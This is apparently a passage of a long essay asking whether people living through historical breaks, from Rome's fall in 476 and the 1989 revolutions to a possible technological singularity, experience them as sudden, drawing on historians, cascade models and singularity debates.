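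Whether Italy was still part of the Roman Empire stayed unclear for decades. Nepos died in 480, and Zeno didn't replace him. Theoderic, a Gothic king, then conquered Italy and ruled it in some respects as the eastern emperor's deputy, though some senators could call him by the imperial title "Augustus". According to Croke, it became quite obvious only by the 530s that the Gothic kingdom was no longer part of the empire.

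The earliest surviving text that definitely dates the end of the Western Roman Empire to 476 is a chronicle that an official called Marcellinus wrote in Constantinople in about 518. He may have been repeating a view that people there already held. A later historian gives the same date in a passage that probably comes from a lost work by Eustathius of Epiphania, written up to 15 years before the chronicle. Even that work would have been written more than 25 years after Romulus lost his throne.

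Marcellinus also dated the fall of the western empire to 454, when its emperor murdered Aetius, the last general strong enough to hold off the barbarians. The ninth-century chronicler Theophanes recorded two traditions. In one, there was effectively no western emperor after 465, and in the other, Romulus was the last. The second made a better story, since Rome's legendary founder was also called Romulus. Byzantine writers counted 1,303 years from one Romulus to the other, although the traditional founding date of 753 BC gives 1,228.

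### Whose break was it?

In 1967, the historian Marinus Wes proposed that the date came from Rome. He argued that the senator Symmachus wrote in his *Roman History*, now lost, that the empire had ended in 476, and that Marcellinus copied him. Many historians agreed, including Arnaldo Momigliano, whose 1973 essay on 476 has a title that means "the noiseless fall of an empire". If Wes is right, the date expresses the grief of Roman aristocrats who realized only in hindsight that they had lost their empire.

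Croke argues that the date was an outsider's judgement. Marcellinus put the eastern consul first when he named both consuls, left out western consuls whom the eastern court hadn't recognized, and gave western emperors the titles that Constantinople allowed them, so his information seems to have come from records there. His phrase for the western empire, *Hesperium imperium*, is rare in Latin prose but matches the usual Greek expression. The senate did well under Odoacer and Theoderic, and a senator looking for the end of the empire would more naturally have chosen 480, when the last emperor whom the senate had recognized died.

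These arguments make it much less likely that Marcellinus depended on Symmachus, but they can't show what Symmachus thought, and Croke says it would be rash to claim that nobody in Italy ever named 476 as the end of the empire. So much writing has been lost that the lack of a surviving statement is weak evidence that nobody made one. If ten people in Italy wrote at the time that the empire had ended, and each text had a one in twenty chance of surviving, the chance that none survived would be about 60 per cent.

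Many people noticed that something was wrong. In the fourth century, the historian Ammianus wrote that Rome was sliding into old age, and Christians and pagans argued about whom to blame. But nobody at the time seems to have identified a final moment. This fits Legewie and Tucci's view that people can identify a turning point only after a new direction has set in, and the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that such breaks are visible only in retrospect.

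### A violent collapse without a date

In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins objects to making the transition sound painless, as historians can when they stress how little people noticed in 476. He recalls in the opening chapter, *Did Rome Ever Fall?*, that until recently few people doubted that invaders had destroyed Roman civilization in the west, and he thinks this older view was largely right.

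Much of his evidence comes from archaeology. Under Roman rule, even fairly poor people in many regions used good pottery and slept under tiled roofs. After the empire lost control, these things became scarce, along with small coins and large buildings. In Britain the change was drastic, and people had stopped making pottery on the wheel within a few decades of the Roman withdrawal in the early fifth century. In Italy the decline was slower and continued well into the sixth century, when the eastern empire fought a long war to recover the country. Comfort fell steeply at different dates in different places, as with the towns and their railways, with no sudden change in 476.

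Peter Heather also argues that the collapse was real. In his account, invading groups took over provinces, and without the taxes from those provinces the empire could no longer pay for the armies it needed to win them back. *Roms Untergang*, a chapter in the German edition of his history, stresses that the eastern half survived the collapse and apparently flourished for another century. This helps explain how an official in Constantinople could write so calmly about the end of the western empire.

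Some people in the western empire saw Roman power end suddenly where they lived. The monk Eugippius, writing in the early sixth century, describes one of the last Roman garrisons on the Danube. A few of its soldiers set out for Italy to collect the garrison's final pay, and barbarians killed them on the way. Their comrades learned of this when the river washed up the bodies. Eugippius wrote decades later in praise of a saint, so he may have embellished the story. But soldiers whose pay stopped would have noticed the end of Roman power even if they didn't know who was emperor.

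### Autumn 1989

When communist governments lost power across eastern Europe in 1989, people could see at the time that something had ended. In East Germany, the objective measures changed almost as fast as the news coverage. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann counts thirteen Monday demonstrations in Leipzig from 25 September, the largest of which drew more than 300,000 people on 6 November. The usual estimates for the first are between 5,000 and 8,000, so the crowds had doubled about once a week by then. The Berlin Wall opened three days after the largest demonstration.

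Even this growth had no single organizer. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, by Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, notes that no group organized the gathering in Leipzig on 9 October, when many people feared that the army would shoot.

Contemporary evidence suggests that well-informed people didn't foresee the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. In June 1989, just after Poland's government made a deal with the opposition, the historian Timothy Garton Ash wrote that "almost no one imagined" such a quick agreement. On 23 October, when the Leipzig demonstrations were already huge, the West German pollster Noelle-Neumann (1989) published evidence in *Surveys Show a Strong Sense of Cohesion after Four Decades of Division* that East and West Germans still felt they belonged together. Active hopes of reunification had nearly disappeared by then, but the two countries reunified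 less than a year later. Her institute had asked people how history books would describe the flood of East Germans leaving for the west, so some people were already wondering whether the events were historic.

Later recollections agree that the fall of the Berlin Wall was a surprise. *Daniel Drezner, on the fall of the Berlin Wall* (2014) quotes the political scientist as saying that he was in East Berlin that autumn and there was "no inkling of a regime in trouble". He adds that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had counted only a few hundred activists in Leipzig. *The Element of Surprise* (2016), a post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, is by a man who was having a beer in a New Jersey pizzeria when he saw people on television climbing on the Wall. He remembers how astonishing it was, though he knows that events had been building for weeks. He also saw those events less often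 than a Leipzig resident who marched every Monday.

The best-known survey is in the economist Timur Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991). At his request, Noelle-Neumann's institute asked East Germans between 17 February and 15 March 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. Most of the others said they had expected it, but not so soon.

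The East Germans were answering from memory and could have been wrong, but people usually overstate how well they foresaw an event. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. East Germans with the same bias would have exaggerated how far they had seen the revolution coming, yet most said they hadn't foreseen it. The wording of the question is a more serious problem, because someone who had expected a bloody uprising could truthfully say that a peaceful one was a surprise.

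### How one person can start a cascade

Kuran explains the surprise by separating what people privately want from what they are willing to show. Many East Germans disliked their government but hid it, because open opposition was dangerous when few others joined in. Their silence helped make the country look loyal to one another.

The explanation uses an idea from the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), who defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group that would have to join before that person did. Take ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests regardless of what the others do, which brings participation to 10 per cent. Everyone else needs to see at least 20 per cent of the group protesting, so nobody else joins.

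Now suppose an official insults the second person, whose threshold drops from 20 to 10. That person joins, so 20 per cent of the group is protesting, which is enough for the third person to join. Each new protester brings in the next until nine people are protesting and only the person with a threshold of 100 stays at home.

The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46. It could have fallen much further with no visible result. If one person had a threshold of 0, two had 20, six had 30 and one had 40, the average would be 26, but there would still be only one protester. Someone who counted protesters would think this country was just as stable as the first, even though its people were much angrier.

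The number of protesters therefore jumps sharply in response to a small change, as the brain may suddenly fall asleep after a slow increase in the pressure to sleep. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, suggests that a government that looks unshakeable can lose its support after an event that is insignificant in itself. The collapse seems sudden to the protesters because their numbers do grow suddenly, and they couldn't see how close the other people in the street already were to joining them.

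Predicting such a jump would require knowing each person's threshold quite precisely. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) discuss a version of Granovetter's model in which groups of 100 are drawn at random from the same population. The groups have nearly the same average threshold, but small differences in their make-up can stop a cascade early in one group and let it continue in another. Better opinion polls would help a little, but communist governments restricted access to their polls. Each issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion warned researchers that it was "not meant for the public, which means not even for your friends and acquaintances".

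The theory is also hard to test because thresholds are hard to observe. It can explain any outcome afterward by assuming that the thresholds were close together if a revolution happened, or that there was a gap if it didn't. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) examines the model on a computer, but a simulation can show only that cascades could work this way. Some people did foresee trouble, however. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a 1969 essay whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, seven years before it collapsed.

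A cascade also doesn't explain how the thresholds became so low. Kopstein, in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, argues that ordinary workers had been weakening the state for four decades, and criticizes accounts that rely on intellectuals to mobilize everyone else. Curry, in *Before the Fall*, complains that few people now remember the dissidents' years of patient work before the Wall opened. Both could be right even though the collapse was sudden, because forty years of resistance might have lowered the thresholds gradually until one more small change was enough to start the cascade.

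### Unimagined, then unsurprising

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), by the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, describes how the last Soviet generation experienced this. Before the reforms of the late 1980s, most people he writes about had never imagined that the system might end. Once it began to collapse, many found they weren't really surprised, and that in some sense they had been prepared for it all along.

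Yurchak explains this through the way people used official language. At meetings of the Communist youth league, members raised their hands for a resolution without paying much attention to its content. Voting was a routine part of meetings, and it left people free to get on with the friendships, music or work they cared about. The slogans never changed, so the system seemed permanent, but people were filling their lives with things the slogans didn't describe. Much of the life people had built remained after the slogans disappeared.

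Yurchak thinks many of these people sincerely valued socialist ideals such as equality and friendship, but found the official rituals dull. In his view, they weren't simply hiding their true opinions, as Kuran's theory suggests. Kuran attributes the surprise to people underestimating how many others wanted change, which a reliable secret ballot could have corrected. On Yurchak's account, many had never thought about whether they wanted the system to end, and would have had no answer ready.

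Saying that an event now seems unsurprising is also different from claiming to have predicted it. A Muscovite could honestly say in 1995 that she had never imagined the end of the Soviet Union and that, looking back, it made perfect sense. Most of the East Germans in Kuran's survey might have agreed with both statements, but the survey covered only the first. Yurchak drew on letters and diaries from the Soviet period as well as later interviews. The diaries can show what people took for granted at the time, but people's feeling that they had been prepared comes mostly from hindsight, and Fischhoff and Beyth's results suggest treating it with some caution.

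### When people date their lives by public events

People can know that an event is historic without experiencing it as a break in their own lives. In *Living in History* (2009), Norman Brown and colleagues tested this without asking anyone to name a turning point. They asked people in several countries to recall a personal memory for each of several ordinary words, then to think aloud as they dated it, to see how often they would mention a public event, as in "we bought that table just before the war".

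Bosnians often dated events in their own lives by the war of the 1990s, and people in the Turkish city of İzmit did the same with the earthquake that devastated it in 1999. New Yorkers remembered the attacks of 11 September 2001 vividly but hardly ever used them to date other memories. Brown and colleagues concluded that a public event organizes personal memories when it changes people's daily lives thoroughly and for a long time. For most New Yorkers, homes, jobs and routines soon went on much as before.

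The method measures how people date their memories, which is only one sign of a felt break. A New Yorker could believe that the world changed in September 2001 and still date the purchase of her sofa by the year she moved into her flat. If Brown and colleagues are right, few people in Italy would have said "before Romulus fell", because the same landlords and officials were still there afterwards. The railway is a much more plausible marker for Thackeray, because it changed how he travelled for the rest of his life.

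The coronavirus pandemic let psychologists collect memories while the event was still recent. Nina Rouhani and colleagues followed about a thousand Americans through 2020 and later asked them to recall the year. *Collective events and individual affect shape autobiographical memory* (2023) reports that people remembered an unusually large number of events from March, when the lockdowns began. The researchers found the same peak when they asked again in later years. This fits the idea that people remember a lot from the time when their daily lives changed.

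The months that followed may be harder to place. For *Lost time* (2023), Daria Pawlak and Arash Sahraie asked people in 2022 to give the year of well-known events from 2017 to 2021. Their errors were about as large for events in 2021 as for events three or four years old. Pawlak and Sahraie suggest that lockdowns removed the holidays, birthdays and journeys that normally help people keep track of time. People may therefore remember clearly when the pandemic began but have little idea how long later events took.

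Neither study used Brown's method, and dating a news story differs from dating one's own memories. A more informative study would give people ordinary cue words in 2030 and count how often they say "before Covid" unprompted. A nurse or someone who lost a parent might say it often, while a retired couple in the country might hardly ever say it.

### Whose testimony survives

Historians can't use cue words to prompt the memories of people who lived in the fifth century. The people whose impressions survive from that period were mostly clergymen, officials and aristocrats, and even their books often disappeared. Symmachus's seven-book history is lost, and the only passage that the historian Jordanes credits to it is about a third-century emperor. Handloom weavers left more evidence, including testimony to parliamentary committees in the 1830s. But members of Parliament chose the questions, and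 the trade was already in trouble when they asked them.

People who notice a break are also more likely to write about it. Suppose that one person in ten feels that the old world has ended, and that these people are ten times as likely as others to leave a written account. Just over half of the accounts will then describe the old world ending, even though nine people in ten hadn't noticed it. Thackeray made his living from essays, and an essay about how little had changed since 1830 would have been harder to sell.

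Later accounts of a revolution are also biased because people have reasons to change their stories. A blog summary of *Now out of never* describes how people who join a growing movement afterwards claim to have long been members of the opposition. If many do this, historians will find evidence of widespread resistance before 1989 and may conclude that the collapse was more gradual and predictable than it was. Anniversaries can instead make a change seem more sudden. Croke notes that conferences in 1976 marked 1,500 years since the fall of Romulus and gave the year 476 new authority, without settling whether that authority was deserved.

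Testimony from the time is free of these later pressures but subject to others. A letter sent from Leipzig in September 1989 can't contain hindsight, but its author knew the Stasi might open it. If Kuran is right, many people who hoped for the end of the regime wouldn't have written that down.

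## Would people inside a technological singularity feel a break?

Historians can look for letters sent from Leipzig in 1989, but we have no account that clearly comes from inside a technological singularity, so writers have had to imagine what witnesses would notice. Some think people would see the world change almost overnight, while others think life would go on seeming ordinary and only later generations would see a break. They disagree about what people can perceive, how fast the change would be, and whose timescale should be used to measure it.

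### Vinge's runaway

The best-known account of a sudden break is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993). Vinge predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than their own, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. That intelligence could design a still greater one in less time, and so on. From the human point of view, all the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye".

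Vinge thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers, who might believe they were only adjusting a few settings. If most objects contained networked computers by then, it could seem as if people's "artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". He did expect some warning signs, with machines taking over more and more skilled jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace faster. He also expected the singularity itself to become a familiar topic, but thought it could still come as a great surprise, since people can expect an event for years without knowing which day it will happen.

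Vinge also described changes that people might miss. He thought better networks and interfaces could gradually make people and their computers more intelligent together, and that the engineers building these tools often didn't recognize this. In 1998, he added that people might mistake a superhuman intelligence for "just another force of nature", noticing its effects without knowing the cause. He still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He denied that anything would become infinite. He had chosen the word "singularity" because it can mean a place where a simple, smooth model stops working.

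These remarks were part of a debate organized by the economist Robin Hanson, who writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. One of the 13, the philosopher Max More, argued that a superintelligence could appear suddenly and still change the world gradually, because it would need money, materials and people's cooperation. Even a sudden advance in machine intelligence might then cause no abrupt change in wages, buildings or anything else that most people see.

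### Kelly's campfire

The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes nearly the opposite view in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his site The Technium that he reposted twenty years later. He argues that people can't perceive a new level of organization until they have reached it. He retells a joke about cavemen chatting around a fire 100,000 years ago. One of them suddenly announces that they are all talking, and the others have no idea what he means. Kelly says this could never have happened, because the path to language was continuous and nobody on it could see where it led. He expects the next hundred years to seem ordinary in the same way.

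Kelly is probably right that nobody noticed language beginning, but there may be a simpler reason. If language took thousands of years to develop, each generation spoke roughly as well as the one before it, and nobody had known a time before language. This wouldn't apply to a change that happened within a lifetime, let alone a month. A hunter who left a tribe that could only grunt and came back to find it telling stories would notice the difference.

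A person can also experience learning language as a break. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, wrote in her autobiography that at six, she understood what words were when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. She wrote this many years later, so she may have remembered the moment as sharper than it was. Unlike the cavemen, she also lived among people who already had language.

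Kelly also repeats a comparison to dreaming that the investor Esther Dyson suggested to him. Dreamers don't know that they could wake up, and they understand what has happened only once they are awake. The comparison supports his claim that people can't see such a change from within, but not his claim that the change is smooth. Recordings of people falling asleep suggest that the brain can change abruptly without the sleeper noticing. People also usually realize that they have woken up within moments rather than after a century.

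Vinge and Kelly could therefore both be right about what people would perceive, because they have different speeds in mind. People might well overlook a transition that took a hundred years and be stunned by one that took a weekend.

### Does the curve always look steep ahead?

Kelly's other main argument is that the steep part of an exponential curve moves as time passes. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots up near the right-hand edge. Suppose something doubles every two years. On a chart that ends today, the curve is highest and steepest today. In ten years the quantity will be 32 times as large, so on a new chart today's value will be only about 3 per cent of the way up, in what looks like the flat part, and the steep part will be at the new edge. Kelly concludes that the singularity people think they see in the steep part is a phantom that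 will always seem near and never arrive.

Michael Lorrey had made a similar point on a mailing list eight years earlier. Den Otter (1998) quotes him in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* as saying that the singularity is always in the future, because people's ability to imagine what comes next should grow as they approach it.

Kelly's argument works for exponential growth, but not for growth with a finite-time singularity. Suppose successive doublings take eight years, four, two, one and so on. Someone who recognizes the pattern after the first doubling will expect it to end eight years later, and someone who recognizes it after the second will expect it to end four years later, which is the same year. Kelly has shown that a steep chart is no evidence of a singularity, but he hasn't shown that every singularity is an illusion.

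Kelly was mainly criticizing the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had published a chart of major events in evolution and technology. It plots the time between events against how long ago they happened, and on logarithmic axes the points fall roughly on a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, which seemed to show that the singularity was happening now. Kelly adds that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have shown a singularity in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, calls the extension "utterly invalid" because a line can't be extended this way on a logarithmic time axis.

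Suppose that important events happened 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on such a chart and seem to shrink to zero today. If Franklin had used only the events on this list that he knew about, the gaps would still have seemed to shrink to zero in our time. To find a singularity in 1800, he would have had to add more events from his own recent past. People easily do this, because recent events are fresher in memory and seem more important. Kelly's objection to lists of great events is therefore a good one, but it depends on how people choose the events.

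People may choose what to measure in the same way. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's debate, thought people pay most attention to quantities that are "just about to peak". They had worried first about exploding population, then about energy use, and then turned to computers. Vinge agreed, but replied that computing still deserves special attention because powerful computers could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence.

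Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but he sees a break in its effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million to 80 million, with far greater consequences.

This answers the objection that no date on the curve is special. A bookseller can ignore the internet while one customer in a thousand uses it, but not when half of them do. The special date depends on the bookseller's business, though, and a farmer or a teacher would have a different one. Kurzweil's example shows how smooth growth can transform people's lives, but not whether they would experience the transformation as sudden.

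### Two clocks

In a speed explosion, growth becomes infinite at a specific date. Chalmers traces the idea to a 1985 article by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and computers as capable as the engineers then take over the job. The designers now think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the next in six months.

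After n doublings, the designers have done 2n years of work. The calendar time that has passed is

2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years.

| Doublings | Speed, compared with the start | Years of work for the designers | Calendar time left before the end of year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 year |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 46 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 34 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 2 minutes |

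Speed becomes infinite at the end of year four on the calendar. It is also correct that the designers never reach that date, because each doubling of speed takes two years on their own clock and the doublings never end.

The change would look very abrupt to an ordinary person. An engineer who checked the machines a week before the end would find them 128 times as fast as at the start, and all further speedup would happen before her next weekly check. The machines, if they had experiences, would find the last hour no busier than any other.

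A person might also live by the fast clock, as one of the engineer's colleagues would if she were gradually uploaded and sped up with the machines. Progress at work would seem steady to her, but the rest of the world would seem to slow down. When she was 1,024 times as fast as before, a friend who took two seconds to answer a question would keep her waiting for what felt like 34 minutes, and a factory that needed three months to make a new chip would seem to take 256 years. She would almost certainly notice this break in the rest of her life, even though progress at work seemed steady.

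Chalmers points out that machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse, but that the two would reinforce each other. If each generation of machines were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence too would pass every finite level within four years. He doesn't expect this to happen literally, because the laws of physics set limits, but he thinks speed and intelligence could both far exceed the human level before reaching them. Yudkowsky later marked his article "obsolete".

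### What if the doublings stop getting shorter?

The 256-year wait for a chip also shows that the simple model leaves out how long a system takes to produce an improved successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines this "generation time". For growth to become infinite by a definite date, infinitely many generations must fit into the time before it. If generations take a year, then half a year, then a quarter and so on, they all fit into two years. But the total has no limit if they take a year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, even though they keep getting shorter. In that case there is no singularity, however large the improvement in each generation.

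Generation times probably can't shrink towards zero, since someone or something has to make and test each new system. Suppose the doublings in the speed explosion take 24 months, then 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, but none can take less than a month. At the end of year four, when the formula without this minimum gives infinite speed, the machines are only 64 times as fast as at the start, and nothing special happens that day. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start. If no doubling can take less than six months, they are 16 times as fast at the end of year four and 64 times as fast a year later. For people living through it, the minimum length of a generation would matter much more than whether the curve had a true singularity.

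They would also find it hard to tell what kind of growth they were seeing. If some ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and continued in this pattern, it would never become infinite, though many people would think an explosion had started. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will become infinite, because it might speed up or slow down later.

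*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests a plausible course in which AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research, then faster and faster as machines take over more of the work, then exponentially again at machine speed, and finally levels off. Even if machines only made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, people would have to cope with a decade's progress every year.

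The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth would stay fast for long enough to produce a singularity. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18, so everything beyond the first thousandfold increase happens in about three days. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, since fast growth often levels off. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. Its growth slowed instead, and a United Nations projection has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

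He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they produced fewer than one. Computer hardware capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies spent far more on research. By 2014, each unit of research achieved about one-eighteenth as much as it had in 1971.

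The hardware example weakens the case for a speed explosion less than it seems to. An eighteen-fold fall over about 21 doublings means each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If machine designers faced the same problem, each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the last instead of 50 per cent, and speed would become infinite after about 4.7 years instead of 4. Growth would become an ordinary exponential only if each doubling needed twice as much work as the last.

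But this calculation assumes that research is only thinking. Thorstad says that sustaining the pace of hardware improvement took enormous increases in capital as well as labour, and a designer who thinks a thousand times faster can't make concrete set any sooner. Together, his evidence about ideas and the argument about generation times make a literal singularity unlikely, though they leave room for a few years of growth fast enough to bewilder people.

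### Who is standing still?

Damien Sullivan, who also took part in Hanson's debate, thought a singularity might be largely a matter of perspective. People who imagine themselves standing still while progress rushes past will find it bewildering, as isolated hunter-gatherers would if they suddenly met an industrial society. But the people who cause the changes, and those who eagerly follow them, keep updating their ideas, so he saw no good reason to think they would lose track.

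Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, supports this by comparing human minds with programming languages. Most programming languages can express any computation that any other can, so a new language may be more convenient but can't compute anything the existing ones can't. If human thought is general in the same way, people could in principle understand whatever a superintelligence discovered.

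Something people could understand in principle may still take them too long to understand, though. Suppose a biologist can read 20 papers a week, and her field produces five a week that matter. If that number doubles every year, she can keep up for only two years. She keeps learning, and the number of papers grows smoothly, but at some point she has to give up following the whole field. Sullivan himself accepted that beings who thought a thousand times faster than people might overwhelm everyone.

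The point at which someone loses track will differ from person to person. Chislenko proposed the term "Concept Horizon", which he preferred to "singularity" because a horizon belongs to an observer and moves when the observer does. In 1998, he thought most people had already reached the point where they couldn't follow how their civilization was developing. If he was right, they had passed it without much drama, perhaps because they could use telephones and supermarkets without understanding either.

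In *The Singularity* (1999), Stewart Brand imagined a society in which some people kept up with the newest technology while others fell so far behind that they could no longer see it, though it still affected them. Only people near the leading edge would be able to understand the world.

Sullivan and Brand suggest that people who fall behind would feel the sharpest break. This seems likely when the change reaches them suddenly, as when their employer introduces a machine that does their job. But people can also fall behind without noticing. A retired couple who never use the new systems, and whose pension and neighbours stay the same, might feel less of a break than the researchers who build those systems.

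### Falling into a black hole

Kurzweil says that the singularity in his title refers to a black hole's event horizon, not to infinity. Nothing inside the event horizon can escape, not even light, so people outside can't see past it. He thinks it is similarly hard, though not impossible, to see past a technological singularity.

The comparison also seems to help those who expect no felt break. According to the web article *event horizon*, an astronaut who crossed the boundary wouldn't know that she had passed it. This is true only if the black hole is large enough. An astronaut falling feet first feels weightless, except that gravity pulls harder on her feet than on her head. At the horizon, this difference shrinks with the square of the black hole's mass. For a black hole of ten solar masses and an astronaut two metres tall, it is about 20 million times Earth's gravity, which would kill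 her before she reached the horizon. For one of four million solar masses, like the one at the centre of our galaxy, it is less than a thousandth of Earth's gravity, so she would feel nothing unusual.

Brand uses the same physics to argue the opposite. He writes that accelerating technology stretches people like taffy, because it pulls at some parts of their lives while others resist. In his comparison the black hole is small, and people certainly notice the stretching.

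We can't tell from the physics which picture is right. An astronaut can pass a point of no return without feeling anything, but so can a canoeist drifting towards a waterfall. The comparison also fails in other ways. A black hole has one event horizon, while everyone has their own Concept Horizon. The astronaut can't send a message back, but people who understand a new technology can explain it to people who don't. And someone who feels nothing at the crossing may still feel what follows. Inside the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the astronaut would have at most about a minute before the growing difference in gravity tore her apart.

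Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a mathematical singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from his choice of coordinates and that nothing infinite happens at the horizon, unlike at the centre. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that measures of AI can mislead in the same way. Suppose a system makes a mistake in one task out of 100, then in one out of 1,000, and then never. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, but the share of correct answers goes from 99 per cent to 99.9 to 100, so a person using the system might barely notice the last step.

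A popular measure from the research organization METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, judged by how long the tasks take skilled people. An infinite result would mean only that a system could do tasks of that kind, however long, with perfect reliability. The system could still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

### A gentle singularity

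In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that so far it was much less weird than it should be. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, even though whole classes of jobs would disappear and progress would be immense. In his view, exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve.

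That is a fair description of an exponential, and it is close to Kelly's argument about charts. But Kelly concluded that the singularity never arrives, while Altman concluded that it had begun.

Altman also says that "wonders become routine". People are amazed that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they are wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. Researchers found a similar pattern with unusual weather, which people stopped remarking on after a few years. But Altman adds that people got used to AI "after some initial shock". A woman who was shocked the first time a computer answered her in fluent prose did feel a break, even if she has since forgotten it. She might feel many small breaks like this over her life without ever feeling a large one.

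Altman is poorly placed to say how the change feels to other people. He saw his company's systems develop before the public did, so he is one of the people near the leading edge whom Sullivan expected to keep up. He also runs OpenAI, which he describes as "a superintelligence research company", and such a company benefits commercially if investors think the change is momentous while customers and governments think it is manageable. He says in his essay that it is both. The essay may still be right, but it is better evidence of how the head of an AI company wants people to see the transition than of how they experience it.

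### One smooth curve?

Whether recent progress in AI forms a smooth curve depends on how it is measured. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The slope changed without a jump in the score, which has since risen fairly steadily at around 15 points a year.

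On a single test, however, steady progress can look sudden. Suppose that the best AI system's odds of solving a typical task on a hard new test start at 1 to 199 and triple every month. The best score will be 0.5 per cent at first, 4 per cent after two months, 29 per cent after four and 79 per cent after six. Someone who follows the scores will see little change for two months and then a leap, although the odds tripled every month.

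An index of many tests smooths out sudden rises in scores on individual tests, because systems master different tests at different times. Similarly, average journey times fell slowly as the railways spread, although each town's journey shortened in a day.

Most people follow neither the index nor the tests. They are more likely to notice when a machine becomes good enough at something they do. Suppose a bookkeeper's firm buys software that gets one invoice in ten wrong, so she has to check all of them. Each new version makes half as many mistakes as the last. For several years she still checks every invoice, and her working day hardly changes. Then a new version brings the error rate below the one in 500 that her manager will accept, and she loses her job within a week, even though the software improved by the same proportion as it had each time before.
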